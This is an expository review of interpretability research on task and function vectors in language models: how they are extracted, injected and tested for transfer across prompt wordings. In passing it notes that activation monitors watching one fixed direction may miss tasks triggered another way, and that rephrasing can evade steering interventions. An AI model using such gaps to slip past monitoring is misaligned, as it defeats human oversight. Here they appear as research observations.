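# Whether Task Directions in Language Models Carry Over to New Contexts and Conversations

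## What a task direction is and what it would mean for one to generalise

A language model given the text "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" will usually continue with "dirty". The two examples are enough, even though the text never mentions antonyms. While the model processes prompts like this one, a researcher can record its internal activity as lists of numbers, or vectors, and derive a single vector for the antonym task from them. Adding that vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", makes the model much more likely to answer "slow". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported this effect for antonyms and, to varying degrees, for other simple tasks, such as translating a word into French or naming a country's capital.

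A vector like this is a task direction, which encodes the task the model is to perform. Researchers are still studying how far task directions carry over to new contexts. The antonym vector, for example, might stop working if the new prompt is worded differently, is in French, or comes twenty messages into a conversation about something else.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an older open model on which Todd and colleagues ran many of their experiments, has 28 of them. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in, so that the vector at each token position is a running sum. This running sum is the residual stream. If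 h(ℓ) is the stream at the last token after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

where m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that works on each position separately, and the a terms are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

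This layout explains why researchers look for the task at the end of the prompt. The model predicts the answer to "clean:" from the residual stream at the final colon, but the evidence that the task is antonyms comes earlier, in "cold" and "small", so attention heads have to bring it forward. Todd and colleagues sum the average outputs of the few heads that most affect performance, and call the result a function vector. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, instead read the whole residual stream at the last token before the answer, and call it a task vector.

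In-context learning means doing a new task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples, while a zero-shot prompt has only the query and sometimes an instruction ("Give the opposite of this word").

Hendel and colleagues put the idea behind task directions into an equation. Let S be the examples, x the query, and T([S, x]) the model's answer when it sees both. In principle that answer could depend on S and x in any tangled way. Their proposal is that for many tasks it comes close to

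T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The earlier layers compress the examples, S, into a vector A(S) that does not depend on the query, and the later layers, f, apply the rule that the vector represents. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the vector would represent something like "colour of" and would not contain the answer, "Yellow". A task direction generalises if f can still use the same A(S) to apply the rule in a context very different from the one that produced S.

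The vector triggers a task that the model can already carry out. Todd and colleagues compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, a short pointer that causes a longer procedure to run. Antonyms show why the vector cannot be a simple shift from question to answer. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "hot" gave "cold". Adding v again would have to give "hot", the antonym of "cold", so 2v would be zero, and v would be zero as well. The later layers must therefore compute the answer, and they also respond to everything else in the prompt.

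Injection means putting a vector into the residual stream while the model processes another prompt. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the stream at the last token. Todd and colleagues add to it, and most later work does the same:

h′ = h + αv

Changing a model's output in this way is called steering, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

The usual measure of whether two vectors u and v point the same way is their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions will nearly always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero, so two nearly perpendicular vectors are hardly more similar than two random ones.

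### Tasks, behaviours and concepts

Most of the tasks in this literature are small, taking one word as input and giving one word as output. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* that fixed vectors work well enough for such mappings but fail when the answer takes several steps of reasoning. The task information can come from examples or a written instruction, and Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) use "task vector" for both in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*. The term also has an unrelated meaning, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its pre-trained weights. Ilharco and colleagues coined it in that sense before Hendel and colleagues borrowed it.

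A behaviour direction represents a style, trait or attitude, such as politeness or a readiness to refuse. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 called it a great idea if they added the direction and declined to recommend it if they subtracted it. Success is a matter of degree, so they had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. They kept the steering strength modest because larger values degraded the text.

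An antonym vector has to pass a different test, because the correct output changes with every input. A general shift in tone or vocabulary will not turn "clean" into "dirty" and "fast" into "slow".

Concept directions mark a property of what a text says, and the best-known example is truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models simple true and false statements, for instance about which country a city is in, and looked for a direction that separates the vectors for the true statements from those for the false ones. People mostly use such a direction for reading, which means projecting the vector for a new statement onto it and checking which side the statement falls on. Marks and Tegmark also injected their direction into models, which could make a model treat a false statement as true.

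All of these directions are in the same residual stream, and researchers inject them by the same arithmetic. Work on politeness or truth can therefore suggest how an antonym vector might fail, but it can't establish that one does, because the directions may have quite different origins. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way a truth direction can form. Keeping track of truth helps the model predict what comes next because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text. An antonym vector that a model assembles on the spot from two or three examples need not have a similar history, and there is no particular reason to expect it to fade or reverse under the same conditions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen,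 Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that directions for factuality and ethics can flip as a conversation goes on, but this is only a reason to check whether task directions do the same.

### Transfer, invariance and stability

"Does it generalise?" runs together several questions that call for different measurements.

To measure transfer, a researcher extracts a vector in one context, injects it in another, and compares how often the model performs the task there with and without the injection. The change of context may be slight (an arrow in place of a colon) or large (ordinary prose in place of a list of word pairs). Transfer can also be partial, as when injection raises accuracy from 5 to 50 per cent on a prompt where worked examples would raise it to 90. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) argues that testing a vector on the wording that produced it is the wrong test for safety purposes,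 since anyone who wants to evade the intervention can rephrase the prompt.

A task direction is invariant if the vectors extracted from different prompts for the same task point the same way, which can be measured without injecting them into a model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) starts from two prompts that ask for the capital of Egypt. One lists other countries with their capitals, and the other says "Map a country to its capital city". They share only the final query, and a competent model answers "Cairo" to both. A high cosine similarity between the two vectors is weak evidence of invariance, because it might come from a shared layout of colons and line breaks. Stronger evidence comes from comparing tasks as well as formats. Antonym vectors from two formats should be more similar to each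 other than an antonym vector and a synonym vector from the same format are.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) states most sharply that these two properties are separate. It reports that function vectors for one relation, such as "opposite of", are nearly perpendicular when the prompt format changes. On that basis, it disputes the inference, which many researchers had made, that function vectors are the model's abstract representation of a relation because they transfer.

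Stability is whether a single direction keeps the same effect and meaning as the context grows, token by token within a prompt or turn by turn in a conversation (a turn is one user message and its reply). An injection that produces antonyms in the first turn might do nothing in the twentieth. Strong activity along the direction might also signal antonyms early on and something else later. According to Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a simple classifier may be able to recover the task from the stream at some token even though injecting that token's vector elsewhere would not produce the task.

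### Two perpendicular vectors, one task

An invented example shows how transfer can succeed without invariance. Suppose a model's residual stream has only three coordinates, and its later layers produce antonyms whenever the first coordinate is greater than 1. A researcher extracts the antonym vector from a list of word pairs and gets v = (2, 8, 0), then extracts it from a set of multiple-choice questions and gets w = (2, 0, 8). Only the 2 in each vector matters for antonyms, and the 8s are by-products of the two formats.

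On a bare prompt the stream is (0, 1, 1). Adding v gives (2, 9, 1) and adding w gives (2, 1, 9). Both make the first coordinate 2, so the model produces an antonym in either case. Yet the cosine similarity of v and w is 4/68, or about 0.06, an angle of nearly 87 degrees. Someone who looked only at cosines would conclude that the vectors represent unrelated tasks. Steering strength also matters. At α = 0.25 both vectors raise the first coordinate by only 0.5, which is too little to change the output, and an experimenter who tried no other value would wrongly report that neither transfers.

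Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give the general form of the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small injections, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where the Jacobian J is a table of how much each output score changes when each coordinate of the stream changes. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v + n has the same effect as v. In the example, n is (0, −8, 8), which turns v into w. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as α grows, and their experiments concern traits such as formality and politeness rather than tasks. Still, the phenomenon seems to extend beyond small examples, since Nadaf cites work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors with the same effect on behaviour.

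Perpendicular vectors might also share no ingredient. Suppose the later layers produced antonyms when either the first or the second coordinate exceeded 1. Then (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) would both work, by separate routes. The cosine is about zero in both examples, so it can't distinguish a shared ingredient from separate routes, but injecting the difference between the two vectors could. In the shared-ingredient example, v − w is (0, 8, −8) and has no effect. The difference is (2, −2, 0) when the routes are separate, and it still triggers the task.

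However, J depends on the prompt. Coordinates that the later layers ignore on a bare prompt may matter on a multiple-choice one, so the 8 in v could make it fail there. Transfer does not require invariance, but the parts of a vector that vary with context are a likely reason for transfer to fail. Invariance does not guarantee transfer either, because two identical vectors would both fail on a prompt whose own content held the first coordinate at −3.

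### Why the answer matters

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds little computation at run time. A reusable task direction would save further computation, since a model that relies on worked examples has to process them for every new query. Software could also monitor the residual stream for activity along a known direction, to detect when the model starts a task it is not supposed to do. Steering doesn't require invariance as long as the vector transfers. But if instructions and examples produce different vectors for the same task, a monitor that checks one fixed direction may detect one and miss the other. Davidson and colleagues draw a similar warning from their own results. In a long conversation, both uses also depend on stability. A direction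 that worked only on the kind of prompt where it was found would be of little use for either purpose, because on that prompt the model is already doing the task and the examples that set it are visible.

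## How task directions are extracted and tested

Researchers make task directions in four main ways. They copy the residual stream at the end of a prompt, add up the outputs of selected attention heads, subtract the average activations without examples from the average with them, or train a vector by gradient descent. These methods can give different vectors for the same task, so a vector may fail in a new context because of how it was made. When a vector succeeds, part of its score may come from how it was tested.

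### Copying the residual stream

Hendel and colleagues use prompts in which an arrow separates each input from its output, so the last token is the arrow after the query. If the query is "Corn", attention heads have moved information about it into the stream at that arrow by the middle layers, and a vector copied from there would represent "Corn" as well as "colour of". They therefore extract the vector using a dummy query, such as "Plum". They run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and record the stream at the final arrow after some layer L. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the recorded vector. The later layers can still use information about "Corn" from the earlier position, but the prompt no longer contains the examples. If the model now answers "Yellow" and does not do so without the replacement, the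 rule came from the vector.

They tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J families, on 18 tasks. The tasks ranged from naming the next letter of the alphabet to translating words and naming a country's capital, and every answer was a single token. To choose the layer L, they tried different layers on a separate development set, and an intermediate layer worked best in every model. With the vector inserted, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Given only the query and no vector, they were right 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

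The results behind these averages vary widely. In GPT-J, the vector raised accuracy at naming the next letter from 16 to 100 per cent, compared with 86 per cent with examples. But accuracy at converting a letter to lower case rose from 0 to only 46 per cent, compared with 100 per cent with examples. In the smallest Pythia model, the vector raised English-to-Spanish translation accuracy from 10 to 26 per cent, compared with 76 per cent with examples.

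Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector for another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the injected task 77 and 78 per cent of the time. So the vector can override the examples in the prompt. The team also made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This is evidence that a task's vector stays similar when the examples change, but all 50 came from prompts with the same arrows, so the comparison did not test changes in format.

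### Summing the heads that matter most

The residual stream at the last token contains much more than information about the task. Todd and colleagues try to isolate the task information by finding the attention heads that bring it there. Their procedure has four steps.

1. For each task, take prompts with ten correct examples that the model answers correctly (they use 100), and average each head's output at the last token.
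2. Make another set of prompts (25 per task) and shuffle the labels, as in "hot: small, big: dirty, clean: cold, fast:". The layout and vocabulary are unchanged, but the examples no longer demonstrate antonyms, so the model is less likely to say "slow".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt again, replacing the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
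4. Repeat this for every head, rank the heads by their average effect, and add up the average outputs of the top few.

Step 3 gives the causal indirect effect of a head. Let a be the head, ā(t) its average output on good prompts for task t, p̃ a shuffled prompt and y the right answer. If f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model gives to y, then

CIE(a, p̃) = f(p̃ with a replaced by ā(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

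The average indirect effect is the mean over M shuffled prompts for each task and over N tasks:

AIE(a) = (1/N) Σₜ (1/M) Σᵢ CIE(a, p̃ₜᵢ)

If H is the set of heads with the highest AIE, the function vector for task t is

v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the heads a in H

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.12 on the shuffled prompt above, and that replacing one head's output with its antonym average raises this to 0.30. The head's CIE is then 0.18. If its CIE on a second antonym prompt is 0.06, its average for antonyms is 0.12. If its average for plurals is 0.04 and these are the only two tasks, its AIE is 0.08. Another head that averages 0.15 for antonyms and 0 for plurals would have an AIE of 0.075 and rank lower, even though it has a larger effect on antonyms. The ranking favours heads that affect many tasks. Because the AIE averages over tasks, the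 set H is the same for every task, and only the average outputs change.

Todd and colleagues use the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. For Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, they use 100 of 5,120. They add the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 in GPT-J). The chosen heads come from several layers, so some of their outputs are added at a different layer from the one that produced them. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that layers add to a running sum, so neighbouring layers largely share a coordinate system.

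### The first results and the ten-example filter

These were the results in 2023, averaged over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capitals of countries, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Zero-shot, without vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled labels, without vector | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
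| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues also injected the vectors into prompts with other layouts and into ordinary sentences.

All the percentages in the table count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 queries right with ten examples. The filter discards the other 40. If the vector then produces 33 right answers among the 60, the reported accuracy is 55 per cent. On all 100 queries, the vector would have produced those 33 right answers plus any it got right among the discarded 40. The reported figure is best read as the share of the model's few-shot ability that the vector recovers. This is sensible to measure, since a vector can hardly trigger a task that the model can't do.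 But it is not the accuracy that a user would see, and it makes models harder to compare, because each model's score, such as GPT-J's 57.5 per cent or Llama's 83.8 per cent, is based on a different set of queries.

When Todd and colleagues removed the filter for GPT-J, the results were very similar, though slightly lower on a few tasks. The filter therefore did not create the effect.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

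In GPT-J, the selected heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attend mainly to the outputs of the examples ("cold", "small"). This attention pattern resembles that of induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "hot" was followed by "cold" earlier in the prompt, the head promotes "cold" when "hot" appears again, but it can't supply the antonym of a word that the prompt has not yet paired with one.

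In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random string of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended, during the repeat, to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To find function-vector heads, they used the causal indirect effect. They took the top 2 per cent of heads on each measure. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The function-vector heads were usually slightly deeper. A typical head of either kind ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the measure used to find the other kind.

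That correlation makes it harder to learn which heads matter by disabling them. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by fixing their outputs at an average value, and disabling induction heads at first seemed to hurt few-shot accuracy. They then spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, even when they spared those that also ranked high on induction. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to find the heads and 19 others to measure the damage.

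Earlier studies reached a different conclusion largely because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affect that measure more than function-vector heads do.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and gradually lose that behaviour, but no heads change in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

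A function vector comes mainly from attention heads that do something other than match repeated tokens, and the model relies on those heads for ordinary few-shot tasks. This makes it more plausible that the vector could work in a new context.

### Cheaper ways to choose the heads

Measuring indirect effects is slow because every head needs its own run of the model on every shuffled prompt. For GPT-J, with 18 tasks and 25 prompts each, that comes to about 200,000 runs.

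In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) replace these runs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. It works back through the network from the predicted answer to estimate how much each component contributed. They use written instructions, which Davidson and colleagues had already shown can yield function vectors. They first mark by hand the words that define the task, such as "antonym" in "Find the antonym". A head scores highly if its attention to those words contributes to the answer. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method processed about 1,340 samples a minute on average, compared with 3 for indirect effects, making it roughly 500 times faster.

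The vectors from these heads also worked better, by up to 19 percentage points. This may be partly because the older method changes one head at a time and can miss heads that have an effect only in combination. But when Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, instead of using one set for all tasks, choosing them by indirect effects worked about as well.

They also put each head's average output back at that head's own location instead of adding the sum at one layer. This improved accuracy by up to 16 points and removed the need to choose a layer. A function vector may therefore seem weak because good head outputs were added in the wrong place.

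The two selection methods picked mostly different heads, but both selections can work. The phrase "the function vector for antonyms" is therefore imprecise, because the vector depends on how its heads were selected.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each head's output from the average attention it gives to each kind of token, then compare the prediction with the actual output. The heads that deviate most are doing something specific to the prompt. Choosing those heads and injecting their deviations gave transfer accuracy comparable to choosing heads by their indirect effects. The method needs only a single forward pass, with no shuffled prompts or backward pass.

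### Subtracting one average from another

The mean-difference recipe doesn't involve choosing heads. A researcher runs the model on some prompts with worked examples and some without, averages the residual stream at the last token in each group, and subtracts:

v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) with examples − mean of h(ℓ) without examples

Nadaf uses 15 prompts of each kind. The method is the one Panickssery and colleagues used for sycophancy, applied to a task instead of a behaviour.

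Subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the activity that any final colon would produce. Without subtraction, adding an average residual stream to a prompt duplicates much of what is already there. This may be why zero-shot accuracy rose only from 5.5 to 9.5 per cent when Todd and colleagues added plain averages at layer 9 of GPT-J. The layer matters too, since a plain antonym average reached 24.3 per cent at layer 12. Hendel and colleagues avoid the duplication by overwriting the stream instead of adding to it.

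The vector left after subtraction reflects both the task and other features of prompts with examples. These prompts are longer and more repetitive, and they establish that answers are short and follow a colon. Those features could help or hinder the vector in a new context. Prompts with shuffled labels would be a stricter comparison group, because they share these features but don't demonstrate the task.

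The simple method works well on many tasks. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, injecting each vector into prompts with the same wording as those that produced it. Accuracy ranged across models from 82 to 98 per cent on past tenses and from 85 to 100 per cent on plurals. On hypernyms (naming the category a word belongs to, as "animal" for "dog"), it was 90 per cent in base Gemma-2-9B but 9 per cent in base Llama-3.1-8B. Steering worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87.

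### Training the vector

All the methods so far derive a vector from activity that the model produces anyway. A vector can instead be trained, by adjusting it until the model gives the right answers.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, begin with the average head outputs that Todd and colleagues use, but keep every head and learn a weight for each. The vector for layer ℓ is

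v(ℓ) = Σⱼ ω(ℓ,j) ā(ℓ,j)

where ā(ℓ,j) is the average output of head j in that layer. They add a separate vector at every layer. The model's own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent changes only the ω values, 448 of them for GPT-J, to make the right answer more likely on prompts with shuffled labels. On 15 language tasks, tested both zero-shot and with five examples in the prompt, the trained vectors had the highest accuracy in 29 of 30 comparisons with four other methods. Zero-shot accuracy on antonyms was 2.3 per cent without a vector, 35.2 with a function vector and 53.5 with a trained one. For English to French, the figures were 0, 23.4 and 53.5. The one exception was picking out the name of a place in a sentence, where the function vector did better.

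Saglam and colleagues count every query, including those the model would get wrong even with examples in the prompt. This may be one reason their function-vector scores are lower than the 48.2 per cent for antonyms and 44.7 per cent for French that Todd and colleagues reported on the same model.

To achieve this gain, Saglam and colleagues collected 10,000 samples per task and trained for about 120,000 steps with 256 prompts in each, far more data than the other recipes need. A vector copied from the model during a few-shot prompt is evidence about how the model represents the task. A trained vector is weaker evidence, because the optimiser will use any combination of head outputs that raises the score, whether or not the model ever combines them that way. Saglam and colleagues found no pattern they could interpret in the learned weights.

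Other work trains different parts of the vector. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the average stream at the arrow tokens and rebuilds it from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Training adjusts each feature's weight to keep the vector effective, with a penalty for using many features. This cut the number of active features by 50 to 80 per cent with little loss of effect. Most of the remaining features that the researchers tested boosted one task or a group of related ones. *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) also learns how much each head should contribute.

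It is still mostly unknown whether trained vectors keep working on longer prompts. Saglam and colleagues tested length, but on a tiny GPT-2 with 9.5 million parameters that predicts numbers rather than text. They trained it to infer a function from example points, up to 41 for linear functions and 101 for small neural networks, and then gave it about twice as many or more. Without the vectors, its predictions got worse because it had never learned to use the later positions. Vectors with trained weights restored its accuracy out to 101 and 201 examples respectively, even when the prompts used to train the weights were only 37 or 25 per cent longer than the longest the model had been trained on. When those prompts were barely longer, the vectors made little difference.

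This result is little evidence about whether a task direction carries over into a long conversation. The longer prompts just contained more examples of the same function, and they were difficult because they used positions that the model had never seen in training. In a conversation, the model can usually handle the positions, but the intervening text is about other things. Saglam and colleagues say they designed the test to disable in-context learning and were not trying to solve the problem of length.

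### What can inflate a transfer score

Injecting a vector requires choosing a layer and a steering strength. Nadaf tries every layer with eight strengths, refines the search around the best strength, and reports the highest accuracy. In a 32-layer model, that is at least 256 settings. If all 256 had a true accuracy of 40 per cent and the researcher tested each on 90 words, the measured scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The highest of 256 independent scores would be about 54 per cent, an overestimate of 14 points. The real overestimate is smaller, because neighbouring layers behave alike and every setting is tested on the same words. It can't explain Nadaf's average improvements of 25 to 41 points over zero-shot prompts, but it could easily obscure a 5-point difference between two wordings.

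Tuning the layer or strength on the test score is a more serious problem for claims about transfer. If the best settings differ between contexts, someone using the vector in a new context would need correct answers from that context to find them. Hendel and colleagues avoid tuning on the test score by choosing the layer on separate data. Todd and colleagues use the same settings for every task, a layer a third of the way through the model and a strength of 1, although they chose these settings because they worked well in practice.

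A vector can also seem more effective than it is when the model already scores well without it. In the table above, GPT-J scores 90.8 per cent with the vector on prompts with shuffled labels, but it already scored 39.1 per cent without it. Those prompts still show what the answers look like, and models can guess some tasks even from wrong labels. The zero-shot figure of 57.5 per cent is lower but more informative. In the tests by Hendel and colleagues, LLaMA 30B picked the first item from a list 96 per cent of the time with no examples, which left almost no room for the vector to improve the score.

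A vector can also improve accuracy on some tasks by promoting every plausible answer at once. Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the real function vectors when both were converted directly into word probabilities. The artificial vector for capitals reached 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for the real one, while the one for antonyms reached only 5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent. Promoting the names of capital cities evidently helps with the first task because the model can use the country in the query to choose among them. Transfer on antonyms is therefore stronger evidence that the model is performing the task than transfer on capitals. Yin and Steinhardt included another useful check, a control vector taken from randomly chosen heads.

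Comparisons with few-shot prompts can unfairly favour the vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on function vectors averages over many prompts. A vector averaged over 100 prompts with ten examples each draws on up to 1,000 examples, while the few-shot prompt it is compared with has ten.

Papers also differ in what they count as a right answer. When an answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues check only the first, so a model that begins "San" would get credit for San José even if it was about to write "San Salvador". Nadaf looks for the answer anywhere in the first few generated tokens. Taken literally, that rule would count "covered" as correct when the answer is "red", and when the task is to give a word's first letter, it would accept almost any text containing that letter.

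Strict scoring of a single token can also miss successes. Pham and colleagues examined 41 failures on antonyms and judged 15 to be real mistakes. They judged the other 26 to be either synonyms of the expected word or prefixes, such as "un-" and "non-", that could have begun a correct antonym.

Longer outputs reveal failures that a single token can't. Pham and colleagues injected an English-to-Spanish vector after the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park" and present the result as a success because the model went on to write Spanish. The vector changed the language of the reply, but the model didn't translate the sentence. It wrote "Me too!", followed by questions in Spanish about Yellowstone and national parks.

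## Transfer experiments across prompt wordings

The claim that function vectors transfer across wordings dates to 2023, when Todd and colleagues called them "remarkably robust" to changes in the prompt. Larger experiments have since supported the claim for many tasks, but in some models the vectors hardly worked with any wording.

### Other templates and ordinary sentences

The function vectors in the 2023 experiments came from prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. Todd and colleagues then wrote 20 other templates with different labels and separators, such as "Input:" and "Output:", "x:" and "f(x):", or a bare arrow. They added the same vectors to GPT-J on these templates, again at layer 9. This raised average accuracy over the six main tasks from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent in the zero-shot setting, and from 32.3 to 76.2 per cent with shuffled examples in the prompt.

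The paper describes this as similar to the results on the original template, which overstates the similarity. Zero-shot accuracy on the original template was 57.5 per cent, and changing a few labels reduced it by nearly a third. The standard deviation was also large, at 16.7 points. Still, these prompts don't specify the task. The correct completion of "Input: fast Output:" could equally be a synonym, a plural or a French translation, so the model has to get the task from the vector.

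The team also put query words into ordinary sentences and let GPT-J continue them. The table gives the percentage of continuations that contained the right answer within five tokens.

| Sentence | Antonym | French | Past tense | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 82.9 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 | 41.7 | 67.2 | 72.2 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 36.0 |
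| While reading a book, I came across the word "x"… | 46.0 | 45.6 | 55.8 | 81.1 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 | 44.2 | 57.2 | 77.0 |

Without a vector, no figure in the table would be above 2.7 per cent. The last prompt is the most informative because it is worded to elicit a synonym. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J gave an antonym instead in about half of the cases. For example, it wrote that "erroneous" can be understood as a synonym for "correct", and "injure" as a synonym for "heal".

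The third sentence was the hardest for the French, past-tense and plural tasks. In English, a verb has to come between "I usually" and any noun, so the answer comes a few tokens later, when the model may no longer be doing the task.

These tests were more lenient than the template tests. Todd and colleagues added the vector at every token the model generated and accepted the answer anywhere in the first five tokens. This may be why the past-tense vector did better in four of these sentences than on the original template, where it scored 19.7 per cent. Adding the vector repeatedly also had side effects. After correctly translating "knight" as "chevalier", GPT-J continued in French about reading a book.

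### Eight wordings for each of twelve tasks

Nadaf ran a much larger test, with eight templates for each of 12 tasks, two in each of four styles. The antonym templates include a plain sentence ("The opposite of fast is"), a code-like expression ("antonym(fast) ="), a question ("What is the antonym of fast?") and a formal version ("Antonym relation: fast maps to"). Nadaf computed a separate vector for each template with the mean-difference method, using prompts with five worked examples and prompts with none.

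Injecting each of the eight vectors into the other seven templates gives 56 pairs per task. The pairs are directed, since moving a vector from the question template to the code template is a different test from the reverse. The six models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Across all tasks and models, there are 4,032 pairs, each tested on 50 words.

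The next table shows accuracy in base Llama on the nine tasks where vectors scored above 10 per cent on their own wording. Nadaf excluded the other three tasks (naming a word's category, spelling a word backwards and reversing the sentiment of a phrase) from the transfer comparison.

| Task | No vector | Five examples | Vector, same wording | Vector, other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
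| Synonym | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capital of a country | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Upper case | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

For most tasks, a new wording lowered scores only slightly. The average loss was 4.3 points in base Llama and ranged from 1.9 to 5.8 points across the six models. Translation into Spanish was the main exception in base Llama, with a loss of 17.6 points. The style of the wording made no detectable difference. In base Llama, vectors averaged 42.4 per cent when transferred between templates of the same style and 43.8 per cent when transferred to a different style.

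Some wordings produced much weaker vectors than others. The vector from "Given the word fast, the antonym is" scored 92 per cent when tested on its own wording, while the one from "fast has the opposite meaning of" scored 10 per cent. For capitals, these scores ranged from 22 to 88 per cent. Vectors that were more accurate on their own wording also tended to be more accurate on other wordings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf concludes that transfer usually fails because the vector is weak, not because the two wordings are incompatible.

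That may well be right, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because it pools all the tasks. Nearly everywhere, plural vectors did well and synonym vectors did badly. These differences between tasks would produce a high correlation even if the choice of source wording made no difference within any one task.

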